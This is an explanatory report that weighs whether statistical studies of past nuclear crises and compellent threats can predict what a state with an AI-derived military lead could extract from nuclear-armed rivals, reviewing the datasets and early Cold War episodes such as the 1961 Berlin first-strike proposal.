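# Do findings from past nuclear crises apply to a military advantage gained through AI?

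## What would be carried over from past crises, and to what?

Nuclear coercion is a nuclear-armed state's attempt to get its way with another state by threatening, openly or by implication, to use nuclear weapons. In the best-known case, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States demanded that the Soviet Union take its missiles out of Cuba, and the Soviet Union eventually did. Political scientists have compiled datasets of this and other nuclear crises since 1945, comparing the two arsenals in each and noting which side gave way. So far they disagree about whether the side with more nuclear weapons tends to win.

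Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now look to the history of nuclear crises to understand an AI lead, meaning a margin in AI capability over a rival that a state can turn into military capability. Suppose that a state with a large AI lead demands that a nuclear-armed rival pull its forces out of a disputed territory or shut down its own AI programme. Past crises show how nuclear-armed states have fared when they made demands of one another, but a forecaster can apply those results directly only if the AI lead brings the sort of advantage that states had in those crises. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a larger advantage. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he holds that it "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

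### The vocabulary of nuclear threats

Deterrence uses a threat to keep another state from doing something. Compellence uses a threat to make another state change what it is doing or give something up. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed the word compellence in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, because English had no good counterpart to deterrence. His example of deterrence is the Western garrison in West Berlin, which threatened a fight if Soviet forces advanced into the city. His example of compellence is the Cuban crisis, where the missiles had already arrived and the United States had to make the Soviet Union remove them.

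Schelling used two cars to explain the difference between deterrence and compellence. A driver who parks across a road practises deterrence, because the oncoming driver then decides whether there will be a crash. If the oncoming driver instead threatens to crash unless the parked car moves, the threat isn't credible while he can still brake, so he has to drive so fast that only the parked driver can prevent the collision. A state that tries compellence likewise has to move first. It also has to set a deadline, because otherwise the other side can delay indefinitely, and make clear how much compliance is enough ("go back" doesn't specify how far). It has to persuade the other side that complying will end the pressure and won't lead to further demands.

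A state that used an AI lead to extract something from a rival would be attempting compellence, while the rival would be relying on its arsenal for deterrence. Evidence that nuclear weapons prevent attacks is therefore weak evidence about whether a stronger state's demands succeed. The distinction between compellence and deterrence is not always sharp. Schelling observed that a threat to make a state stop something it is already doing has some of the character of compellence, and this would apply to a demand to halt a running AI programme.

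The weaker state can deter the stronger one if it has a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. American missile submarines on patrol are the standard example, since an attacker would have to find all of them at once in an ocean that blocks radar and muffles sound. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed such forces on the podcast 80,000 Hours. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, Britain relies on submarines alone, and Winter-Levy said a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

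Mutual vulnerability is the condition in which each side has a secure second strike against the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for most of the Cold War. Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, dates mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that grew out of this condition, to the late 1950s. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), much of the American advantage disappeared from the early 1960s onward. This difference of a few years matters because several of the most serious Cold War crises happened around then, and a crisis from before mutual vulnerability is a different kind of evidence from one that came after it began.

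Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces, such as its missile silos, rather than its cities. A state that plans for counterforce hopes to reduce retaliation by destroying some of the opponent's weapons before they can be launched.

Where neither side can do that well enough, strategists in Schelling's tradition focus on resolve, which is how much risk of nuclear war a state will accept rather than give way on an issue. Winter-Levy called this contest a "balance of nerves" rather than a balance of power, and gave Russia as his example. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet on matters that Russians care about enough, Moscow can limit American pressure by raising the danger of escalation. Schelling used the example of a pedestrian who stops a truck by stepping in front of it to show that a threat can work even when carrying it out would hurt the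 threatener more, provided that the other side believes it.

A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because the war would be ruinous for the state that started it. One way around this is brinkmanship, in which states compete by raising a shared risk of nuclear war until one side gives way. A state can then threaten to let the danger grow without threatening to start a war on purpose. In his address of 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the United States would answer any nuclear missile fired from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere with a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union. Schelling argued that, whether or not this was rhetoric, merely affirming the policy must have made it somewhat more likely that a single atomic explosion would set off a full-scale war. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, count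 accidents and problems of self-control among the sources of this risk.

### Four kinds of advantage

Nuclear superiority means a larger or more capable nuclear arsenal than the opponent's, whether or not the opponent can still retaliate. That definition is too coarse for the present question, because whether the opponent can still retaliate is the very thing that an AI lead might change. The AI literature has its own coarse term, "decisive strategic advantage", for a lead so great that the leader can maintain it indefinitely and turn it into lasting global power. Winter-Levy complained that the phrase runs several different things together. Four situations need separate names:

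- *Numerical advantage*: the leader has more warheads, but each side keeps a secure second strike.
- *Damage limitation*: the leader can reduce, but not remove, the harm that the rival's retaliation would do.
- *Disarming strike*: the leader can credibly threaten a first strike that leaves the rival unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons in any serious way.
- *Non-nuclear superiority*: the leader is ahead in conventional, cyber or economic power, and the rival's arsenal is intact.

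The statistical studies mostly concern numerical advantage, which they usually measure by comparing arsenals. In most of the crises they cover, the side with the smaller arsenal could still have done terrible damage. Pimpale argues that for decades no nuclear power could have disarmed its rivals without provoking devastating retaliation. If he is right, few past crises involved more than a numerical advantage, and those few must date from the early Cold War or have involved very small arsenals.

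Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* suggests why extra warheads might count for little in a nuclear crisis. It separates military strength from the power to hurt, and argues that opposing strengths can cancel each other but pain and grief cannot. Having ten times as many warheads as a rival does not remove any of the rival's. Schelling's example was the West's failure to intervene in Hungary in 1956. Western governments did not believe that the Soviet bloc was stronger or would suffer less in a war. They stayed out because the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to react, to make Hungary not worth the risk. This is an argument rather than a finding, and the studies that compare arsenals with outcomes in effect test it.

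Strategists disagree about the value of damage limitation even without AI, and Winter-Levy described two camps. Most academic theorists of deterrence hold that once a substantial number of weapons would get through, the relative size of the surviving forces hardly matters. In their view, even a strike that destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would leave enough to devastate the United States. The other camp, which has long had the support of American government policy and some academics, thinks that losing two cities is enormously different from losing twenty, and that a state able to limit its losses can make more believable threats to escalate.

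Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, illustrated the second camp's point with an example. If a strike destroyed 295 of a rival's 300 missiles, a president might well see an attack with the remaining five as a different prospect from one with all 300. The percentages can mislead, though, because weapons can survive in groups. An attacker who found every truck and silo but missed one loaded submarine could face up to 200 warheads, and its damage limitation would have failed almost completely. No technical threshold separates damage limitation from a disarming strike. The distinction depends on how much loss a leader would accept, which Winter-Levy considers a political question that nobody can settle in advance.

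Nuclear strategists call a disarming strike a "splendid first strike", and Pimpale calls it "nuclear primacy". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses "strategic monopoly" for the wider condition in which one state has completely upset the nuclear balance and has its rivals at its mercy. Lalwani listed three ways to take away a rival's second strike: destroy the weapons, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build missile defences good enough that retaliation poses little threat. A state could combine them, so that its defences would have to stop only the weapons that survived the first strike.

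The AI argument often depends implicitly on this kind of advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for the first state with superintelligent AI to gain what the paper calls a decisive military advantage. The AI would have to produce a very rapid or discontinuous jump in military capability, because rivals could match a gradual one. It would also have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. The paper takes no position on whether either condition will hold, but accepts both for the sake of argument to show that a race on those terms would be extremely dangerous.

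The word "credibly" in the definition of a disarming strike also matters, because a state could have the capability on paper and still be unable to use it for coercion. No state can rehearse such a strike on the real targets. A president told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty, to take Lalwani's example, might reasonably wonder whether the system was foolproof. The rival has to be persuaded as well, since a government that thinks its submarines are safe has no reason to yield.

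Non-nuclear superiority is the one advantage for which history offers extreme cases. Winter-Levy estimates that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic weight, yet they have had little success in making it act against its wishes. An AI lead might widen such gaps without changing any nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result "subnuclear dominance". They list weapons that might produce it, including a cyberweapon able to destroy a state's critical infrastructure all at once, exotic electromagnetic-pulse devices and next-generation drones.

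Superiority of this sort can still bring gains, despite the North Korean case. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points to proxy wars, in which nuclear powers generally neither use nor threaten nuclear weapons and the side with the stronger conventional forces can usually expect to win. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) An American president would probably not risk nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, so a China that had won the AI race could expect to gain there even if every American missile still worked. It could not expect the same from invading American territory, because what the stronger side can gain is limited by how much the weaker side has at stake.

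### The two positions

The dispute over whether the old findings apply concerns damage limitation and the disarming strike. If an AI lead brought only more warheads, or only better drones and a richer economy, there would be many comparable past cases, however one interpreted them.

One position is that resolve and fear of retaliation would still decide outcomes. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think that nuclear-armed states will probably keep their second-strike forces alive, and that as long as they do, there is a limit to what anyone can extract from them. Even a state that seemed able to disarm its rival would have to risk its own cities on an untested belief, and its leaders would also have political and moral reasons to hold back. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* includes another argument for this position, from RAND Corporation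 scholar Edward Geist. He suggests that AI may help deception more than detection, so that a would-be attacker sees less clearly than before.

The other position is that the relationships found in past crises would no longer hold. Pimpale argues that a state able to carry out a disarming strike would have enormous leverage over everyone else even if it never fired a weapon, because it could credibly threaten to win almost any war. Hendrycks and colleagues compare sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. On this view, past crises are a poor guide because the weaker side nearly always kept some ability to retaliate.

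The two camps agree on more than this suggests. Winter-Levy grants that if AI did undermine nuclear deterrence, the leading state could become unrivalled in its ability to threaten and coerce. Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether AI could neutralise an arsenal, but they expect that a state which managed it first could dictate terms to the rest of the world. Much of the disagreement is therefore technical, about what AI could find, hit or block, and data on past crises can't show whether AI could track a submarine. Past crises could help with the political question of how much danger must remain for a stronger state to hold back, or for a weaker one to refuse its demands.

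## What did the statistical studies find?

The statistical studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Some compared states that had nuclear weapons with states that did not, others compared the sizes of two arsenals, and the most recent looked only at cases in which a state threatened to use a nuclear weapon. They also define success differently. Studies of crises can count a victory won by fighting, while studies of compellent threats count a threat as successful only if the other side gives in.

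The January 2013 issue of *International Organization* included two studies with opposite conclusions. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) found that states with nuclear superiority are more likely to win nuclear crises. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons do little to make a state's threats more effective. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2014) counted both among the most widely discussed statistical studies of nuclear weapons.

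### Winning a crisis

The studies that found an advantage rely on the International Crisis Behavior data set, which scholars at Duke University and the University of Southern California maintain. In *Winning with the Bomb* (2009), Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal used it to study 36 crises in which at least one participant had nuclear weapons. These crises contained 79 crisis dyads (pairs of opposing states in one crisis). For each pair, they recorded whether one side or both had nuclear weapons and which side prevailed. According to *Compelling with the Bomb*, a 2024 draft by Downes and Glaser that reviews these studies, a state with a nuclear monopoly over its opponent was more likely to prevail, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had nuclear weapons.

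Beardsley and Asal estimated how possessing nuclear weapons affects a state's chance of winning a crisis, regardless of how many warheads it has or whether either side mentions them. Crises in which only one side had nuclear weapons are the closest cases in their data to a disarming strike, since in both situations the weaker side can't respond with nuclear weapons. The resemblance is only partial, because a state that never had nuclear weapons has arranged its defence without them, perhaps with the help of a nuclear-armed ally, whereas a state facing a disarming strike would lose a deterrent it had relied on.

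Kroenig studied 52 pairs of states (dyads) in 20 crises where both sides had nuclear weapons, and found that the side with nuclear superiority was more likely to win. This held after he controlled for conventional military strength and for the way states select themselves into nuclear crises. He also found some support for the idea that political stakes affect the outcome. In his theory, superiority works through resolve, since a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war is willing to run a greater risk of one. The 52 pairs provide less evidence than their number suggests, because pairs in the same crisis are not independent of one another.

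Neither study measured whether threats succeeded. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's (2017) book on nuclear coercion, cites an earlier analysis that found no coercive threat in roughly 85 per cent of the observations in the crisis data set. It gives the example of the Congo in 1964, when Belgian paratroopers used American transport aircraft to rescue hostages from rebels and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The data set records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the Americans had not threatened the Soviets and the Soviets had conceded nothing. Many studies also treat the 1991 Gulf War as an American crisis victory, although the threat failed. Iraq rejected the ultimatum to leave Kuwait, and the United States won by fighting.

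Downes and Glaser searched both sets of cases for demands backed by a nuclear threat and found them in 6 per cent of Beardsley and Asal's cases and 17 per cent of Kroenig's, or about five and nine pairs of states respectively. Beardsley, Asal and Kroenig would not regard this as a flaw, because they hold that opponents take account of a nuclear arsenal in every crisis its owner enters, whether or not anyone mentions it. Downes and Glaser think that nuclear weapons were irrelevant to the great majority of these crises. If they are right, larger arsenals may be linked to victory because the states that build them have other strengths that Kroenig's controls missed.

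In *The Disadvantage of Nuclear Superiority* (2023), Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin used Kroenig's data to argue nearly the reverse. As Downes and Glaser describe the argument, a state with a small arsenal has good reason to avoid a crisis with a much stronger state, so if it enters the crisis anyway, it probably cares a great deal about the issue. The stronger state can enter crises over lesser matters. The weaker side's threats are therefore more believable, and the stronger side may decide that the possible gains aren't worth the risk of a nuclear strike. Fanlo and Sukin's evidence, like Kroenig's, concerns the outcomes of crises between nuclear powers, few of which involved a nuclear threat. Downes and Glaser accept the reasoning about who enters a crisis but don't assume that a state's interests depend on the size of its arsenal.

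### Getting another state to comply

Sechser and Fuhrmann began their study of threats with a theory of when they work. A threat is more likely to work if the challenger can seize whatever is in dispute, because a target that expects to lose a province anyway may prefer to give it up without a fight. A challenger can also threaten to inflict so much pain that resistance isn't worthwhile, but the target will believe this only if the challenger would lose little by carrying out the threat compared with what it hopes to gain.

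In their view, nuclear weapons rarely help with either. They can't take territory or rescue hostages, and a nuclear attack might destroy the thing the challenger wants. A state that used them to extract a concession could also expect sanctions, isolation, further nuclear proliferation and new alliances against it. States fighting for survival might accept these consequences, but a state demanding a change in someone else's behaviour seldom has that much at stake.

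These costs don't depend on the target's ability to retaliate. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, a state that could use AI to disarm a rival would escape nuclear retaliation but still face much of what has made nuclear threats unconvincing against states without nuclear weapons. An AI lead could help a state more in taking what it wants by force, if it also produced much stronger conventional forces. That would strengthen the state's threats for a reason that has little to do with the nuclear balance.

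Sechser and Fuhrmann tested the theory on Sechser's Militarized Compellent Threats data set, which contains 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001. In each episode, at least one state demanded a material change in the status quo and threatened force, in words or through actions such as troop manoeuvres. Several states sometimes made a demand together, so the episodes yield 242 pairs of challenger and target. The data exclude clashes in which nobody made a demand, and demands between states already at war. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful only if the target voluntarily met all the demands and the challenger did not have to use force.

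Challengers had nuclear weapons in 49 of the 242 pairs, and their threats succeeded in ten of those 49, or about 20 per cent. Challengers without nuclear weapons succeeded 32 per cent of the time. Challengers with a nuclear monopoly over their target succeeded 16 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent in all other cases.

Sechser and Fuhrmann then adjusted these raw rates for the conventional balance, the history of conflict between the two states, the stakes, and whether the challenger had mobilised or demonstrated its forces. After these adjustments, the predicted chance that a threat would succeed was 41 per cent for a challenger without nuclear weapons and 29 per cent for one with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Against targets without nuclear weapons, the predicted chances were 40 per cent for non-nuclear challengers and 24 per cent for nuclear ones.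 The safest reading is that nuclear weapons gave challengers no detectable benefit, not that they made threats less effective.

The study tested five measures of nuclear strength: possession, the number of weapons, which side had more operational warheads, the ratio between the two arsenals and the difference between them. (A ratio alone treats two warheads against one the same as 20,000 against 10,000.) None of these was related to success. Relaxing the definition of success, first to allow limited force that killed fewer than 100 of the target's people and then to allow partial compliance as well, didn't change this. Neither did restricting the data to the years after 1945. However, all five measures describe possession or warhead numbers, so they can't distinguish a state that could destroy its rival's arsenal from one that only had a larger arsenal.

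Brinkmanship theory suggests that a nuclear advantage should also make a state bolder, since it has less to fear from escalation. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested this by comparing how often challengers staged a show of force. Nuclear-armed challengers did so about 78 per cent of the time and others 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate was 75 per cent both for challengers with a nuclear monopoly and for the rest. This fits poorly with Kroenig's explanation, though a show of force is a crude measure of how much nuclear risk a state will accept.

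By Sechser and Fuhrmann's measure, nuclear states chose easier disputes than other states did, so harder disputes do not explain their low success rate. The measure classed demands over territory or leadership as high-stakes. Such demands made up 51 per cent of those from nuclear challengers and 72 per cent of those from others. Several of the nuclear states' failures concerned things that the target could have given up with little harm to its security. North Korea refused to release the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968, and Iran refused to free the embassy hostages in 1979. A model that estimated jointly whether a state would make a threat and whether the threat would work gave much the same result. The measure of stakes is rough, since a government can care intensely about humiliating the United States even when no territory is involved.

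Sechser and Fuhrmann's 20 per cent is the success rate of compellent threats made by states that had nuclear weapons, not of nuclear threats alone. Most of the threats were conventional, including NATO demands over Kosovo and South African demands that its neighbours stop supporting African National Congress rebels. Downes and Glaser, who count 50 such pairs instead of 49, found a nuclear threat in only six. Sechser and Fuhrmann acknowledge the difference. They were testing whether a nuclear arsenal strengthens all of its owner's demands, so they needed to include cases in which no one mentioned the arsenal.

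Studies of crises and studies of threats disagree most sharply about cases in which only one side has nuclear weapons. Beardsley and Asal found that the nuclear state tends to prevail, while Sechser and Fuhrmann found that its threats fail five times out of six. Both could be right, because a state can win by force after its threat fails, as the United States did against Iraq in 1991. A state with nuclear weapons usually has enough conventional power to win a war against one without them. The threat data are more useful for forecasting what a state with an AI lead could obtain by demand, and the crisis data for forecasting who would come out ahead once fighting is included.

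### Threats to use nuclear weapons

Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, narrowed the question to nuclear threats themselves. In the 2024 draft of the article, they define a nuclear compellent threat as a demand that the target change the status quo, backed by a threat to use a nuclear weapon if it refuses. The threat can be tacit, such as a nuclear alert, and even explicit threats are seldom blunt. During the Suez crisis of 1956, for example, Soviet leader Nikolai Bulganin asked the British prime minister what situation Britain would be in if stronger states attacked it with "rocket weapons". In the draft, Downes and Glaser identify ten threats in nine cases since 1945 and judge that three succeeded.

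| Year | Challenger | Target | Demand | How the threat arose | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States | Japan | Unconditional surrender | Surprise | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union | Britain, France | Withdraw from the Suez Canal region | Surprise | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union | Britain, France, United States | Withdraw from West Berlin | Selection | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union | Britain, France, United States | Withdraw from West Berlin | Selection | No |
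| 1962 | United States | Soviet Union | Withdraw missiles from Cuba | Both | Yes |
| 1969 (June) | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks | Selection | No |
| 1969 (August) | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks | Selection | Yes |
| 1969 (October) | United States | Soviet Union, North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Selection | No |
| 1973 | United States | Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | Surprise | No |
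| 2001–02 | India | Pakistan | End support for cross-border terrorism and hand over suspects | Selection | No |

The list is short because the definition excludes most of the famous nuclear confrontations. Downes and Glaser name twenty cases they left out. In just over half, the threat was deterrent, as with American threats over the Taiwan Strait in the 1950s. Others lacked a demand or a nuclear threat. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state later claimed that nuclear threats had brought China to terms in the Korean War. Downes and Glaser excluded this case because none of the ways the United States supposedly conveyed the threat survives scrutiny.

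A threat counts as a success here if the target complied and the threat plausibly contributed, even if it wasn't the only cause. Japan surrendered after two atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union had also invaded Manchuria on the day of the second, and historians still argue about whether the bombs or the invasion mattered more. Britain and France halted their operation at Suez after a Soviet threat, but scholars almost unanimously credit American economic pressure, so Downes and Glaser do not count that threat as a success.

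With only ten cases, one judgement can change the success rate considerably. Sechser and Fuhrmann count China's return to talks in 1969 as a failure under their strict definition, and call it a feeble success at best, because China made no concessions once talks began. Downes and Glaser answer that the Soviet Union had demanded only talks. Counting the Soviet threat as a failure would lower the rate from 30 per cent to 20, and counting Suez as a success would raise it to 40. Two of the ten threats barely qualify as threats. In 1969 President Nixon ordered a nuclear alert without making clear to the Soviet Union what he wanted, and in 1973 he sent Egypt a veiled warning about what might follow if the two superpowers clashed there. Without those two, the rate would be three in eight, or about 38 per cent.

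Downes and Glaser's explanation is more useful than the rate. It starts from James Fearon's work in the 1990s on how states enter crises. Before issuing a challenge, a government weighs its own strength and interests against what it can observe of the other side's, and the target does the same before refusing. Either government can back out at each later step, and those with less power or less at stake tend to do so. By the time someone makes a nuclear threat, the two states still involved are fairly evenly matched. One may have many more warheads, but the other has probably stayed in because it cares more about the dispute. The arsenals and interests that were visible at the start therefore don't predict who will yield. The outcome depends on signals during the crisis that show one side that the other will risk more than expected.

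Downes and Glaser call this the selection pathway. In the Berlin crises, for example, the Soviet Union started the confrontations despite a large American advantage in nuclear weapons, but Khrushchev kept extending his deadlines and finally dropped them, so American officials concluded that he would not follow through. In 2001–02, India massed 800,000 troops on the border with Pakistan and left them there for months, while its officials mentioned nuclear weapons only as a response to Pakistani first use. Pakistan's president made superficial concessions and soon reversed them.

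A threat can also surprise its target. A government may enter a war or crisis without knowing that the other side has nuclear weapons, or thinking that they have no bearing on it, and so have no chance to stay out because of them. The nuclear balance then matters for the first time when the threat arrives, and a large advantage should help the challenger. Japan in 1945 is the clearest case, since its leaders did not know that an atomic bomb existed. Cuba is a mixed case, because Khrushchev expected to install the missiles before the United States noticed them. Suez shows that surprise isn't enough by itself. The Soviet Union had taken no part in the fighting until it made its threat, but it had little at stake and, according to the draft, lacked the means to strike the countries it threatened with nuclear weapons.

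Two of the four threats that involved surprise succeeded, compared with one of the six others. Downes and Glaser's theory would predict this, but the samples are tiny, and the two surprise threats that failed had obvious defects. Downes and Glaser say that only one case went through the long series of escalations that their selection argument describes. They also treat the two pathways as ends of a scale. A government at the start of a crisis may take the nuclear balance into account but discount it heavily because nuclear war seems remote. If the threat comes earlier than expected, the balance can still have some further influence.

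If states weigh each other's arsenals before they enter a crisis, Sechser and Fuhrmann could find no link between arsenals and successful threats even if arsenals mattered a great deal. The main effect of arsenals would have come earlier, in determining which states made challenges and which refused. A null result in crisis data is therefore weak evidence that a nuclear advantage gives a state no benefit.

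The distinction between selection and surprise applies to an AI lead. Suppose a state secretly developed the ability to find its rival's submarines and missile trucks, and revealed it during a confrontation that had begun over something else. The rival would have entered the crisis believing its deterrent was safe. Its position would be more like Japan's than the Soviet Union's in Berlin, and under Downes and Glaser's theory, the challenger would have a better chance than the overall record suggests. If the rival had known about the capability for years, it would have avoided confrontations it expected to lose, and the crises that did occur would again involve well-matched opponents.

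Downes and Glaser also separate the size of an arsenal from the harm it can do. They reject Kroenig's view that extra warheads help when both sides have large forces that can survive an attack. They argue that a threat's success should depend on how much more damage the challenger could inflict than it would suffer, and on how much it would suffer in absolute terms. A challenger that is less vulnerable to retaliation should succeed more often. Warhead counts are a poor measure of the damage each side could inflict on the other, which an AI lead would change if it made a disarming strike possible. Downes and Glaser also list the two sides' relative interests, the absolute size of the challenger's interests, norms against using nuclear weapons and the conventional balance as influences.

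Concessions made before any threat are harder to study. A weak state might give way because it expects a nuclear demand, and data sets of threats or crises would not include the concession. Downes and Glaser doubt that this has happened. A government has little reason to concede early when the demand may never come and it could usually still comply afterwards, and a large concession would be conspicuous. Nicholas Anderson, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro proposed in 2019 that merely acquiring nuclear weapons can bring concessions. Downes and Glaser reply that three of these scholars' four cases involve allies rather than adversaries. The fourth, American recognition of the People's Republic of China, has other explanations, such as the wish to isolate the Soviet Union. Their doubts about early concessions are reasonable for the past, but they depend on the target being able to wait. A state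 that expected its rival's AI lead to keep growing might see less reason to delay a settlement.

### Coverage since 2001

The data in all of these studies end before 2025. Sechser and Fuhrmann's end in 2001. Beardsley and Asal's study dates from 2009 and Kroenig's from 2013, and Fanlo and Sukin reused Kroenig's cases. The most recent threat in Downes and Glaser's draft is India's, in 2001–02. The most recent cases they excluded are the 2017 exchanges between the United States and North Korea, which they classify as deterrence.

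The war in Ukraine is the largest gap. The draft discusses it without coding an outcome, and suggests that Russia might make a nuclear compellent threat if it were losing, which could gain at least limited concessions. It also argues that the nuclear balance itself hardly mattered, because no one expected an all-out nuclear war. The West worried instead about limited nuclear use, which became more plausible once Russia failed to win quickly. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, mentions a 257-page index of Russian statements related to nuclear threats and of international responses to them, which researchers at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs compiled through June 2023. A new study could draw on such an index, but researchers would still have to separate the deterrent threats from the compellent ones and judge whether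 any of them worked.

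## Has any state ever come close to a disarming advantage?

Declassified war plans and briefings are a better guide than warhead counts to whether one side could have disarmed the other. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, American officials repeatedly estimated how a nuclear war with the Soviet Union would end and how many Americans it would kill. That period and a few later episodes are the closest historical parallels to the advantage some writers expect from AI.

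### The American monopoly, 1945–49

For four years after Hiroshima, until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, no state could retaliate against an American nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. The United States therefore already had the advantage a disarming strike is meant to achieve.

This advantage was limited because the United States had few bombs. Declassified figures put its stockpile at nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. Bombers would have had to carry the bombs deep into Soviet territory. The Soviet army could also have retaliated by overrunning much of Western Europe.

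American leaders did not use their nuclear monopoly to force Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe or to stop the Soviet bomb programme. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the land and water routes into West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, the type that had attacked Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The Soviet Union kept up the blockade until May 1949, after an airlift had shown that the Western powers could supply the city. Soviet pilots harassed the transport planes but never tried to shoot them down. The American bombs may partly explain that caution, though the Soviet Union had other reasons to avoid a war so soon after 1945.

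### Why states without nuclear weapons defied states with them

The Berlin blockade was the first of many challenges to a nuclear state by a non-nuclear one. China attacked American troops in Korea in 1950, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Iraq ignored American threats in 1990. Avey's *Tempting Fate* cites a widely used list of conflicts that contains 16 wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, and 19 in which neither side had nuclear weapons. These counts contradict the political scientist Robert Pape, whom Avey quotes as writing that coercion is virtually certain to succeed when nuclear capabilities are completely one-sided. They don't show that a monopoly has no effect, since nuclear states are mostly strong ones with many disputes.

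Avey finds that leaders of the weaker states often took the bomb into account and planned around it. Like Sechser and Fuhrmann, he holds that using a nuclear weapon has drawbacks even when the victim can't retaliate, and he adds the risk of harming friendly states. A non-nuclear state can therefore fight if it keeps the nuclear state's losses small enough that these drawbacks outweigh the benefit of a nuclear strike. It can also add to the drawbacks, for example by finding a third country to restrain its opponent.

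Surprisingly, this implies that a non-nuclear state with strong conventional forces has to be more careful than one with weak forces, because it poses a greater danger and gives its opponent more reason to use nuclear weapons. Wars under nuclear monopoly should therefore mostly involve states that are much weaker than their nuclear-armed opponents.

Avey's argument bears directly on coercion of a state that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. If an AI lead allowed a state to disarm Russia or China, the victim would still have large conventional forces. On Avey's reasoning, a state with such forces would have to behave more cautiously than Iraq did in 1990, so the frequency of small wars under nuclear monopoly may overstate how much it would resist. His cases also include only open disputes, which leaves out states that did nothing because they were too weak to have any options. A monopoly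 might have been most effective against those states.

### Superiority and preventive war in the 1950s

Once the Soviet Union had the bomb, some Americans argued for preventive war, meaning an attack made now because the enemy will be stronger later. Pre-emption, by contrast, means striking first on evidence that the enemy is about to attack. In 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, Orvil Anderson, after he publicly advocated attacking Soviet atomic facilities. Three years later President Eisenhower privately wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. By early 1955 his administration's basic security policy had formally rejected preventive war, but pre-emption stayed in American war plans.

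Eisenhower also had a secret group, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, estimate each year how a nuclear war would turn out. The National Security Archive (2014), a research institute that collects declassified documents, published summaries of the subcommittee's reports. In 1957 the subcommittee described four scenarios for a Soviet attack in 1960. In one, American retaliation left the Soviet Union unable to deliver another nuclear attack on the United States. But the Soviet attack would already have killed an estimated 46 million Americans if their air defences were ready, and 85 million if they were not.

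The 1958 report described a hypothetical Soviet attack in 1961 that would have killed 50 million of 179 million Americans. American retaliation would have killed 196 million people in the Soviet bloc and China within 30 days. The subcommittee concluded that the balance of strength would then favour the United States. Both of the report's scenarios began with a Soviet attack, so they did not show how many weapons an American first strike would have destroyed. Eisenhower learned from them that a superior country could lose more than a quarter of its population and still end the war stronger than its enemy.

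The political results were mixed. Avey reports that the historian Marc Trachtenberg and the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press all found that the American advantage brought significant benefits in early Cold War crises. But the advantage did not prevent those crises from starting. In November 1958, when American forces were far stronger, Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin.

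### The 1961 plan for a limited first strike

The best-documented proposal for something like a disarming strike dates from the second Berlin crisis. In June 1961 Khrushchev set a new deadline of December for a German peace treaty that would make West Berlin a neutral city. President Kennedy and his advisers doubted that conventional forces could defend West Berlin.

Kennedy had a large nuclear advantage. The American war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP-62), covered 3,423 weapons on 2,258 aircraft and missiles. Soviet forces were harder to count, but in September intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had only about 20 launch pads for intercontinental missiles. Most of its striking power was in bombers, which normally used no more than 46 home bases.

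Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, argued in the memorandum *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) that SIOP-62 was the wrong plan for this crisis. It would kill up to 54 per cent of the Soviet population within the first 72 hours. The attack would also be so large that Soviet forces would see it coming and have time to launch. Kaysen proposed a much smaller surprise attack on the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States.

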